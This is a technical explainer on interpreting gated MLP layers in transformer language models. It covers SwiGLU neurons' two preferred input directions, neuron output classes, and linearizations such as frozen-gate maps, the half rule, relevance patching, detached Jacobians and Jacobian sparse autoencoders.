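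When the gate reading is large and positive, doubling both readings roughly quadruples the activation. *PowLU* (2026) attributes extreme activations during SwiGLU training to this quadratic growth. *DeepSeek-V4* limits them by clamping $u$ between −10 and 10 and capping the gate at 10, so no activation can exceed about 100 in size. This made training more stable without hurting performance. Clamping also adds another nonlinearity to the analysis, because an activation stops depending on $u$ once $u$ reaches its limit.

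### Two preferred input directions

For large positive $g$, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is close to $gu$. With a GELU gate the error is about 2% at $g = 2$. With a SiLU gate it is 12% there and falls to 2% at $g = 4$. A product of two numbers is also a difference of two squares:

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big].$$

Each square depends on a single direction in the residual stream, because $g + u = (w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}})\cdot x$ and $g - u = (w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}})\cdot x$. The activation is strongly positive when the input lies along the sum of the two weight vectors, which makes the first square large, and strongly negative when it lies along their difference, which makes the second square large.

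A pure product would respond in the same way to an input and to its opposite, since both readings change sign and their product does not. The gate function removes most of one of these two responses:

| $g$ | $u$ | $g\,u$ | $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$ | $\text{GELU}(g)\,u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 8.57 | 8.99 |
| −3 | −3 | 9 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −3 | −9 | −8.57 | −8.99 |
| −3 | 3 | −9 | −0.43 | −0.01 |

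The activations at $x$ and $-x$ sum to exactly $gu$ (8.57 + 0.43 = 9) because both functions satisfy $\sigma(g) - \sigma(-g) = g$. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) uses identities of this kind as one step in recovering a gated layer's weights.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reach the same directions from the gradient, which for large $g$ is

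$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

When $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, the gradient points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ for positive $u$ and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ for negative $u$. The second direction has the opposite sign to the one above because moving along it raises a negative activation towards zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this in Gemma 3 4B. Strong activations fell into two about equally common groups. The gate reading was positive in both, while $u$ was positive in one and negative in the other. For 300 neurons from three layers, the average direction within each group roughly matched the prediction. They therefore treat every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of $u$, with opposite output vectors.

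This picture depends on $g$ and $u$ being similar in size. At $g = 6$ and $u = 1$, the gradient is $w_{\text{gate}} + 6w_{\text{up}}$, which points mostly along $w_{\text{up}}$, the direction the linear reading uses. The picture also depends on the two weight vectors being nearly perpendicular, as they are in the models surveyed. If their cosine similarity were 0.5, the largest positive product for inputs of a given length would be three times the size of the largest negative one. When $g$ is close to zero, $\sigma(g)$ is about $g/2$, so the activation is about half the product $gu$, whether $g$ is positive or negative.

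### What gated neurons write back

A gated neuron's input directions determine when it is active, and its output vector determines what it adds to the residual stream. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified neurons by the cosine similarity between these vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They counted two vectors as aligned if the absolute value of their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. The sign does not matter when comparing the gate and output vectors, because reversing both $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ gives the same neuron.

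The shares in the table are for OLMo-7B, an open model with about 352,000 MLP neurons.

| Class | $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | Typical effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Aligned | Adds more of a direction already present | 0.1% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | Removes a direction already present | 0.2% |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Not aligned | Strengthens what $u$ reads, if the gate is open | 34.7% |
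| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Not aligned | Weakens what $u$ reads, if the gate is open | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Not aligned | Aligned | Adds or removes the gate's direction, in proportion to $u$ | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Not aligned | Not aligned | Writes a direction it did not read | 54.6% |

Suppose that $u$ measures how strongly the model already promotes or suppresses "review" as the next word, and the gate measures whether the model predicts a verb. A conditional enrichment neuron with these inputs makes "review" more likely if the model was already promoting it and less likely if the model was suppressing it, but only when the model predicts a verb.

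Gerstner and Schütze applied the method to 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Among neurons that write to a direction they read, conditional enrichment is the most common class in the early-middle layers of every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, neurons that write to a direction they read make up 25% of all neurons and up to 50% in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of them are conditional enrichment neurons. The last layers have fewer neurons that write to a direction they read, and many of these belong to the depletion or proportional change classes. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in their middle-late layers. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ goes from positive in the first layers to negative in the last.

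This order differs from what earlier work found in ungated models. In GPT-2, neurons that remove the direction they detect occur mostly in the earlier layers. So findings about GELU neurons may not apply to SwiGLU neurons, even in otherwise similar models.

The shares in the table depend on the cosine cutoff of 0.5. That corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is far from identical, but two random vectors in a residual stream of width 4,096 would typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. Many neurons in the orthogonal output class are just below the cutoff rather than near zero, so a lower cutoff would move many of them into other classes. The classification also uses only the weights. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons add related facts to a concept, for example "Dublin" to "Ireland", but they had not yet tested this by removing the neurons.

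Gerstner and Schütze's case studies help explain why the two reading vectors are usually close to perpendicular. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well", and both its gate and its linear reading respond to signs that "well" is coming, which they call double checking. Two perpendicular weight vectors, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can each have a cosine of 0.7 with their sum, (1, 1), which gives the positive term in the difference of squares. A neuron that used (1, 0) for both readings would have a positive activation for half of all inputs in the plane, while one that uses both vectors has a strongly positive activation only in the quadrant around (1, 1). Inspecting either reading alone would therefore give a vaguer idea of what the neuron responds to.

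Treating the SiLU as a smooth ReLU would miss part of what another neuron does. This neuron normally suppresses "again". On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate reading is slightly negative, so $\text{SiLU}(g)$ is too. The linear reading is positive, so the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "again" instead. With a ReLU gate, the activation would have been zero. Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons because they looked interpretable, and all are in the last few layers, so we can't infer from them how common this behaviour is.

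### What the product and the gate contribute

There are at least two compatible explanations for why the product helps. One is that a gated layer can fit curved functions with fewer parameters. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (Queiruga, 2026) starts from the fact that a ReLU layer computes a piecewise linear function, while a ReGLU layer computes a piecewise quadratic one. If an interval is divided into $n$ cells of width $h = 1/n$, with one neuron switching on at each boundary, the linear pieces can match the target function at the boundaries but not its curvature, so the error is proportional to $h^2$. The extra weights of a gated neuron can match the curvature too, which makes the error proportional to $h^3$. Doubling the number of neurons therefore divides the error by eight for a ReGLU layer and by four for a ReLU layer.

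Small trained networks came close to this. Their error scaled as the parameter count to the power −3.12 with gating and −2.18 without. The gated layers kept an advantage on most problems with several input variables, but on a dataset of California house prices both exponents were −0.09. Queiruga notes that the effect requires smooth targets and may not dominate in large models.

The other explanation is that gating speeds up training. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks through the neural tangent kernel, a table whose entry for two training examples measures how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. Gating multiplies each entry by approximately $x_i \cdot x_j / d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. This factor is small for unrelated inputs in a high-dimensional space, so learning one example interferes less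 with the others. For $n$ random inputs, the kernel's condition number, which limits how fast training converges, drops from order $n/d$ to order $n/d^2$. In the paper's experiments, which included GPT-2, gating had little effect on the gap between training and test loss, so its benefit seems to be mostly a lower training loss.

A layer may not need the product in every neuron. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) divided the parameters equally between gated and ungated units. On one dataset, this lowered perplexity by 0.3% to 1.65% compared with SwiGLU in all 11 configurations. On another, it did better than SwiGLU at two of three model sizes. The models had at most about a billion parameters.

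The shape of the gate function seems to matter less, as long as the model trains with it from the start. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) replaced the SiLU with a function that peaks at $g \approx 0.88$ and then falls back to zero, so a large $g$ closes the gate. The final loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million.

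Models already trained with SwiGLU depend on the tail. In the 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models, only 5% of gate readings were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55% of the summed squares of the activations. From a baseline of about 3.55, capping the positive tail raised the loss by 0.12, and removing it raised the loss by 0.96. The approximation $a \approx gu$ relies on this tail because $\sigma(g)$ approaches $g$ there. The two preferred directions therefore come from the gate that current models were trained with, and a gated model with a closed tail could perform about as well without them.

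## Linear maps that reproduce an MLP at one input

Two matrices can describe an MLP layer at a single input. The Jacobian gives the change in the output for a small change in the input. The frozen-gate map, which holds every neuron's multiplier fixed at its value for that input, gives the output itself. The two matrices are the same for a linear layer but differ for the MLPs in current language models. A matrix that exactly reproduces the layer's output for one input can poorly predict its output for another.

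### One GELU neuron

Take an ungated MLP without biases, with pre-activations $z = W_{\text{in}}x$. The Jacobian $J$ and the frozen-gate map $F$ are

$$J(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma'(z)\big)\,W_{\text{in}}, \qquad F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma(z)/z\big)\,W_{\text{in}},$$

where $\text{diag}(v)$ is a matrix with the entries of $v$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Only the middle factor differs. In $J$ it holds the slope of the activation function at each pre-activation, and in $F$ it holds the neurons' multipliers, so $F(x)\,x$ equals the layer's output exactly. The Jacobian instead satisfies $\text{MLP}(x+\delta) \approx \text{MLP}(x) + J(x)\,\delta$ for a small change $\delta$.

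For the GELU, the slope is $\Phi(z) + z\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. At $z = 1$ the slope is 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083, while the multiplier is only 0.841. On a graph of the GELU, 1.083 is the steepness of the tangent at $z = 1$, and 0.841 is the steepness of a straight line from the origin to the same point on the curve. The two lines give different predictions when the pre-activation moves away from 1:

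| New pre-activation | Actual change in activation | Change predicted by the slope | Change predicted by the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.000 | −2.167 | −1.683 |
| 0 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.841 |
| 1.01 | 0.0108 | 0.0108 | 0.0084 |
| 1.1 | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 1.113 | 1.083 | 0.841 |

The slope is much more accurate for small changes, and its error shrinks faster as the change gets smaller. Cutting the step from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the slope's error by about 100 and the multiplier's by only about 10. But the multiplier is exactly right if the pre-activation drops to zero, and more accurate than the slope if it drops to −1.

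The slope and the multiplier can have opposite signs. At $z = -1$, the GELU's slope is −0.083 and its multiplier is 0.159. A component that slightly raises this neuron's pre-activation therefore lowers its activation, although the frozen-gate map assigns that component a positive contribution to the activation.

Multiplying the Jacobian by the input does not reproduce the output. For each GELU neuron, slope times pre-activation exceeds the activation by

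$$z\,\sigma'(z) - \sigma(z) = z^2\varphi(z).$$

This excess is 0.242 at $z = 1$, peaks at 0.29 near $z = \pm 1.4$, and is close to zero when the pre-activation is near zero or far from it. For the SiLU, it peaks at 0.44 near $z = \pm 2.4$. These amounts are small for one neuron, but a layer adds up thousands of them, and later layers process the result.

A ReLU has no excess. Its slope and multiplier are both 1 for positive pre-activations and both 0 for negative ones, so $J$ and $F$ are the same matrix. For the excess to vanish at every $z$, the activation function must satisfy $z\,\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)$. The only solutions are straight lines through the origin, whose slope may differ on each side of zero. These include the ReLU and a few relatives, but no curved function. If the neurons in a ReLU layer have biases, the matrix times the input gives $z - b$ rather than $z$ for an active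 neuron with bias $b$, so the constants have to go into a separate term.

### One SwiGLU neuron

For a gated neuron the mismatch is larger. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is $a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x a = \text{SiLU}'(g)\,u\;w_{\text{gate}} + \text{SiLU}(g)\;w_{\text{up}}.$$

At $g = 2$ and $u = 1.5$ the activation is 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64. The gradient times the input is 3.27 from the first term plus 2.64 from the second, or 5.91, more than twice the activation.

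Freezing the sigmoid inside the SiLU at its value of 0.88 removes part of the excess. Both terms become 2.64 and the total becomes 5.28, exactly twice the activation. The factor of two comes from the product. With the sigmoid frozen, the activation is a constant times $g$ times $u$. Scaling the input up by 1% raises both readings by 1% and so raises their product by about 2%, and the gradient times the input measures this proportional rise. (The squared-ReLU neurons of Nemotron 3 Nano have the same factor of two, for the same reason.)

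A researcher who wants a linear map that gives 2.64 therefore has to freeze something else or divide by two. There are at least three ways to do so, and they give different maps:

| Linear map for the neuron | Weight on $w_{\text{gate}}$ | Weight on $w_{\text{up}}$ | Map times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.64 | 1.76 | 5.91 |
| Gradient with the sigmoid frozen | 1.32 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| The same, halved | 0.66 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
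| Whole gate, $\text{SiLU}(g)$, frozen | 0 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| Sigmoid and $u$ frozen | 1.32 | 0 | 2.64 |

The last three rows all reproduce the activation exactly but divide it differently between the inputs. In the earlier example, a neuron promotes "mind" when its gate detects "in" and its linear reading detects "keep", and its activation is 0.73 when both words are present. Freezing the whole gate assigns all of the 0.73 to "keep", freezing the sigmoid and the linear reading assigns all of it to "in", and halving assigns 0.37 to each word. A researcher therefore can't use exact reconstruction to choose among these three methods.

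### The half rule

Halving has become the usual choice in attribution, which aims to divide a model's output among the parts that led to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of attribution methods, starts from a number such as the logit of the predicted token and works backwards, splitting each unit's share among the units that feed into it. LRP requires conservation, meaning the shares in every layer add up to the same total. In the simplest version, a unit's share is its activation times the gradient. The excess of a curved activation function and the doubling at a product both break conservation in that version.

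Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, repaired both problems for Mamba, a type of language model that uses a recurrent state in place of attention and multiplies the result by a SiLU gate. For the SiLU, they treated the sigmoid as a constant, which leaves the function linear. For a product of two quantities $p$ and $q$, they rewrote the output as

$$y = \tfrac12\,pq + \tfrac12\,[pq]_{\text{const}},$$

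where the software treats the bracketed copy as a constant when it computes derivatives. The value of $y$ stays the same and its gradient halves. This is the half rule. Applied to a SwiGLU layer together with a frozen sigmoid $s(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, it gives the frozen-gate map

$$F(x) = \tfrac12\,W_{\text{out}}\Big[\text{diag}\big(s(g)\odot u\big)\,W_{\text{gate}} + \text{diag}\big(\text{SiLU}(g)\big)\,W_{\text{up}}\Big].$$

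Multiplying by $x$ turns each of the two terms into $\text{SiLU}(g)\odot u$, and half of their sum gives the layer's output.

The correction matters more with depth, because without it the share assigned to a path through ten gated layers would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times too large. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the sum of all input shares under the plain gradient method was far from the model's output score. The sum under the corrected method was much closer, and the paper attributes the remaining difference to biases, whose contribution does not come from any input.

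Treating only one of the two factors as a constant would also have conserved the total. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues preferred halving because it keeps the gradient's direction, and it gave better attributions when they compared the two.

The half rule can also mispredict the effect of removing one part of the input. Removing either word from the input of the neuron above lowers its activation by the full 0.73, so no set of shares can both match the effect of each removal and add up to the activation. The gradient with only the sigmoid frozen gives each word 0.73, which matches each removal but adds up to 1.46. The half rule gives shares that add up correctly but understates the effect of each removal by half.

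### Relevance patching

Circuit researchers usually measure a component's importance by activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace the component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and record the change in the output. Each component needs a separate run, so this is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

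*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) kept this procedure but changed the gradient. Its method, relevance patching, freezes the denominators in the normalization layers and the multipliers in the activation functions, and applies the half rule in models with gated MLPs. The attention patterns were not frozen in these experiments, so the gradient also passed through the softmax.

They compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. This is the "John, Mary, John" test again, but in full sentences. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the activation patching results.

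| Model | Gated MLP | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | No | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | No | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | No | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | No | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | No | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
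| Qwen2-0.5B | Yes | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | Yes | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

For MLP outputs, RelP did better in every model, and in GPT-2 large it turned a useless estimate into a very good one. For attention outputs, the gains were mostly small, and in GPT-2 small RelP did slightly worse (0.962 against 0.979). RelP's estimates remain mediocre only in Qwen2-7B, which is considerably larger than the other models, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger models.

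The GELU neuron suggests a partial explanation for why a deliberately wrong derivative predicts interventions better than the true one. Swapping two names can change an activation by a lot, and when the activation drops far, the multiplier predicts the change in the neuron's output better than the slope does. But RelP also freezes the normalization layers, which earlier work had identified as a major source of attribution patching's errors in the residual stream. Because the comparison changes how both the MLPs and the normalization layers are treated, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the MLPs.

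RelP also did well at selecting parts of a model. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits chosen with RelP preserved about as much of the model's behaviour as circuits chosen with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs and needed ten steps here. Arora and colleagues have since applied RelP to individual neurons, with attention patterns also frozen, to find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. Attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through interpretable units, also rely on a model linearized at one prompt. In Arora and colleagues' version, the frozen terms affect only the backward pass, and they test each circuit by ablating the rest of the original, nonlinear model. The linear map is used only to choose candidates, so an error in it leads to a worse circuit rather than a false conclusion about how well the circuit works.

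### Linearizing a whole model

If every layer has a frozen-gate map, so does the whole network. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed it for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The method freezes three things at their values for one prompt: the denominator in each normalization layer, the attention patterns, and the gate in each MLP. In a SwiGLU layer it freezes the whole of $\text{SiLU}(g)$, so the signal passes only through the linear reading $u$. Differentiating the frozen model then gives one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and the final vector $y$, from which the model predicts the next token, is

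$$y = \sum_i J_i^+(x)\,x_i.$$

Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, after the software command that makes a quantity constant. It is a frozen-gate map, not the model's true Jacobian. Golden also computed the true Jacobian, and multiplying it by the input gave a result far from the model's output.

The detached Jacobian reproduced the output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. In a revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reduced the error to below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit arithmetic. The error shrinks as precision increases, so it is rounding error. The identity is exact for any model built from these parts without biases, trained or not, so the small error confirms that the code is correct but is not evidence about language models in particular.

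The contents of the matrices could still be informative. Golden used singular value decomposition to write each one as a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. In the main example, Llama 3.2 3B continues the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". The strongest output directions lay close to the vectors for plausible next tokens, including "most" and "first". Many of the input directions matched words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", while others had no clear relation to it.

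A few pieces dominated each matrix. Golden measured this by the stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, which is 1 when only one piece has nonzero strength. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, and values were higher for later tokens. The same analysis works layer by layer. In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, the directions were unreadable in the early layers, and the word "only", another plausible continuation, appeared at layer 19.

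The choice of what to freeze in the MLPs limits what such an analysis can show. Golden's map contains $W_{\text{up}}$ as a matrix, but the gate weights affect it only through the frozen numbers. If a neuron detects "in" with its gate and "keep" with its linear reading, the map connects the neuron's output only to "keep". A map built with the half rule would connect the neuron's output to both and reproduce the same output, but its singular vectors would generally be different.

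*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) extends the linearization to the whole transformer, writing it as a single array with four indices that gives the influence of every entry of every input vector on every entry of every output vector. The array has to cover both positions and vector entries because attention mixes positions while MLPs mix the entries within a position. The paper represents each activation function as multiplication by $\sigma(z)/z$ and multiplies the maps for all layers together. For a text of 128 tokens and a residual stream of width 2,048, the full array would have about 69 billion entries. In practice, the paper computes only the part for one output position, and its experiments use moderate text lengths and mostly models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

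Atad and colleagues used the array to rank input tokens by influence, then masked the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far the model's final vector moved. A better ranking should cause a larger change. In BERT and in an image model, their rankings beat every method based on combining attention patterns. In models that predict the next token, the advantage mostly disappeared. On Pythia-1B, their best score was 3.708, the same as the score from averaging attention patterns and adjusting for value vectors, the residual stream and normalization. Including the MLPs therefore added little to this kind of ranking in the models that circuit research mostly studies.

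### Is a language model locally linear?

A function is usually called locally linear around a point if one linear map, plus a constant, describes it throughout some neighbourhood of that point. A ReLU network has this property almost everywhere. Any smooth function is locally linear in a weaker sense, because its tangent approximates it closely near the point. The frozen-gate map of a GELU or SwiGLU model meets neither standard, because it matches the MLP exactly at one point but has the wrong slope there.

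Despite its title, the first version of Golden's paper states that the detached Jacobian "will be extremely different" a short distance away from the input. The revision describes the model as "pointwise" linear instead. Golden adds that the neighbourhood may matter less for language models because their inputs are tokens, which map to a discrete set of embedding vectors. This is true of the first layer's input, but an explanation of a circuit is normally supposed to apply to more than one prompt, and replacing one word moves the input far outside a small neighbourhood.

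There is a more basic problem with taking exact reconstruction as evidence. Any function $f$ can be written as $A(x)\,x$ for any nonzero input, and in many ways. For a vector of width 3,072, the requirement $A\,x = f(x)$ is a set of 3,072 equations in about 9.4 million unknown entries. One solution needs no knowledge of the function's workings at all:

$$A(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x^\top}{x^\top x}.$$

This matrix reproduces the output exactly and has a stable rank of 1. Its only output direction is the model's final vector, which will usually decode to likely next tokens, and its only input direction is the input embedding, which decodes to the input token. So a map with no information about the mechanism would pass several of the tests that make the detached Jacobian look meaningful. The detached Jacobian does contain more information, since it comes from the model's weights and has additional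 singular vectors that aren't determined by reproducing the output. Evidence for its value has to come from those additional vectors or from predictions about other inputs.

*TensorLens* offers a bound on the error at nearby inputs. If $T_X$ is the linear map computed at input $X$, and $\mathcal F$ is the model, then for a change $\epsilon$

$$\|T_X(X+\epsilon) - \mathcal F(X+\epsilon)\| \;\le\; \|T_X\|\,\|\epsilon\| + \|\mathcal F(X+\epsilon) - \mathcal F(X)\|.$$

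The bound is correct but weak. Its last term is the change in the model's output, which is also the error from predicting no change at all, so the linear map's guarantee is worse than that of a constant prediction. The proof uses only that the map is exact at $X$, so the same inequality holds for the uninformative matrix above, with its own norm in place of $\|T_X\|$. Atad and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose their way of splitting the activation function for its simplicity and did not derive it as the best approximation.

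Atad and colleagues' experiment on relations is better evidence because it tests the map on inputs that weren't used to compute it. A relation is a pattern such as the link between "teacher" and "school" or "doctor" and "hospital". They computed the linear map of Pythia-1B for three examples of a relation, averaged the maps, and applied the average to new subjects. They counted how often the averaged map's top answer matched the model's. On most relations, it matched more often than the top answer from an earlier method based on the Jacobian. On some, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods were close to random guessing, which they attribute to the limits of describing the model with linear maps.

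So a frozen-gate map can carry over to new inputs, at least when they are similar enough to the original. The prompts for each relation had the same template and token length, and the test included only cases where the correct answer was among the model's top 20 predictions. The comparison may also favor the frozen-gate map, because the Jacobian method was designed to start from a vector partway through the model and here had to start from the input embeddings.

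In steering experiments, Golden took the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the model's own vectors at that layer. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B normally continued with "same scene as in the previous question", but with the mixture it described the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as a sign that the map captures semantic content, and three pilot examples give that some support. But the steering works only because the first phrase's map, applied to the new prompt, produces something very different from what the model computes on that prompt.

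Predicting the effect of a change around a known input is a separate task, and linear models sometimes do it well. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) uses a linear model with only 32 dimensions to describe how GPT-2 large's internal state changes from layer to layer. On tasks such as detecting toxicity and irony, that model reproduces almost perfectly how much the final output shifts when a researcher adds a vector at each layer, and the agreement improves as the language model gets larger. The result holds within a given context and concerns the response to a change. The Jacobian describes that response for small changes, but the frozen-gate map was not designed to.

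## How far a linear approximation of an MLP holds

A linear map can approximate an MLP near one input, or on average across a dataset. The Jacobian is the natural map for small changes around one input. For a dataset, researchers fit a linear surrogate, a single matrix plus a constant chosen to approximate the MLP's outputs on thousands of tokens. An accurate surrogate would be more useful for circuit analysis than the Jacobian, because path expansion could use the same matrix for the MLP on every prompt.

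A linear approximation can be accurate near one input but poor across the whole input distribution, or the reverse. Two ReLU neurons with opposite input weights and the same output vector together compute $|z|$, which is exactly linear near any input except zero. But if $z$ and $-z$ are equally common, the best single line is flat and explains none of the variation. The function $3z + 0.01\sin(1000z)$ is an example of the reverse. The line $3z$ is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the function's slope at a single point can be anything from −7 to 13, so that slope predicts only the effects of tiny changes.

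### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025) tested the local kind of linearity by describing an MLP in terms of features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The weight of each feature is its coefficient. An encoder gives every feature a score. In the TopK version, the $k$ highest scores become the coefficients of their features, and all other coefficients are zero. A decoder then computes the weighted sum.

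Farnik and colleagues trained one SAE on the vectors $x$ entering an MLP and another on the vectors $y$ leaving it. This gives a function from input coefficients $s_x$ to output coefficients $s_y$: decode the input features into a vector, apply the MLP, and encode the result. With ordinary SAEs, an active output feature tends to depend a little on many input features, which makes the connections hard to read. The training loss therefore includes a penalty on the function's Jacobian:

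$$\mathcal L = \text{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|$$

The two MSE terms are the mean squared errors of the reconstructions $\hat x$ and $\hat y$. The penalty is a constant $\lambda$ times the average absolute value of the connections between active features. Penalizing absolute values pushes many connections close to zero while letting a few stay large.

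Computed directly, this Jacobian would be far too big. With 32,000 features on each side it has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only $k$ features are active on each side, typically 32. Farnik and colleagues apply the TopK step to the input coefficients a second time inside the function. This leaves the coefficients unchanged, since only $k$ of them are nonzero anyway, but it makes the derivative with respect to every inactive feature zero. All the nonzero entries then fit in a $k \times k$ matrix, which has 1,024 entries for $k = 32$. They obtain it by multiplying the MLP's Jacobian by the active decoder directions on one side and the active encoder directions on the other. Training a pair of SAEs this way took 72 minutes, against 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty cost little more than training two SAEs without it. (*SCALAR*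 (2025) extends the formula to an MLP together with the residual stream that bypasses it.)

Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of open models built for research. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, setting $\lambda$ to about 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser and reconstruction only slightly worse. The features scored about as well as those of ordinary SAEs on an automated test of interpretability. One of the strongest connections is between an input feature and an output feature that are both active on words such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction.

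Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model with randomized weights to check whether the penalty would produce a sparse Jacobian in any network, trained or not. The randomized model's Jacobian was much less sparse than the trained model's, and the penalty made less difference. This control was worth running because some of the same researchers had found that ordinary SAEs get similar interpretability scores on trained and randomized transformers.

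### Changing one feature

A derivative close to zero rules out an effect only for small changes. Farnik and colleagues therefore subtracted 1 from the coefficient of an active input feature, which is a large change because the median coefficient was 2.5. They compared the resulting change in each active output feature with the Jacobian entry for that input and output feature. The two were nearly the same size for 97.7% of 10 million such pairs in Pythia-410M.

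They also varied one input coefficient over its usual range and plotted the output coefficient. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were zero up to a threshold and then jumped to a straight line, and 2% had some other shape. A likely reason most were straight is that changing one feature out of 32 moves each neuron's pre-activation only slightly, and the GELU is nearly straight over short distances.

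The 97.7% figure weights every pair equally, including the many with almost no connection. The mean absolute Jacobian entry in that layer was about 0.002, while output coefficients can exceed 6, so for a typical pair the correct prediction is that subtracting 1 has almost no effect. In most of the failures, the Jacobian entry is near zero but the output feature changes a lot, so these pairs could account for a large share of the total change.

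Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied whole transformer blocks, each an attention layer and an MLP, using ordinary SAEs on the residual stream. The large changes in coefficients come from the TopK step. If a feature's score falls just below the cutoff, its coefficient drops to zero, and another feature enters with a coefficient close to the cutoff. When Li set one input feature to zero, the selection of output features changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. In those cases, features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in coefficients, on average. A $k \times k$ Jacobian has no entries for the features that enter, because they were inactive when it was computed.

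Li then compared two ways of using the derivative, measuring error relative to the size of the true change, so 0 is exact and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. In Pythia-70M, predicting the new scores but keeping the original selection gave a median error of 0.739. Predicting the scores of all 32,768 features and selecting the top 16 again gave 0.121. The second method would be exact if the block were linear along the change, so most of the first method's error came from the SAE's selection rule rather than the block. A pair of ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients change continuously, had an error of 0.075 even with the original selection.

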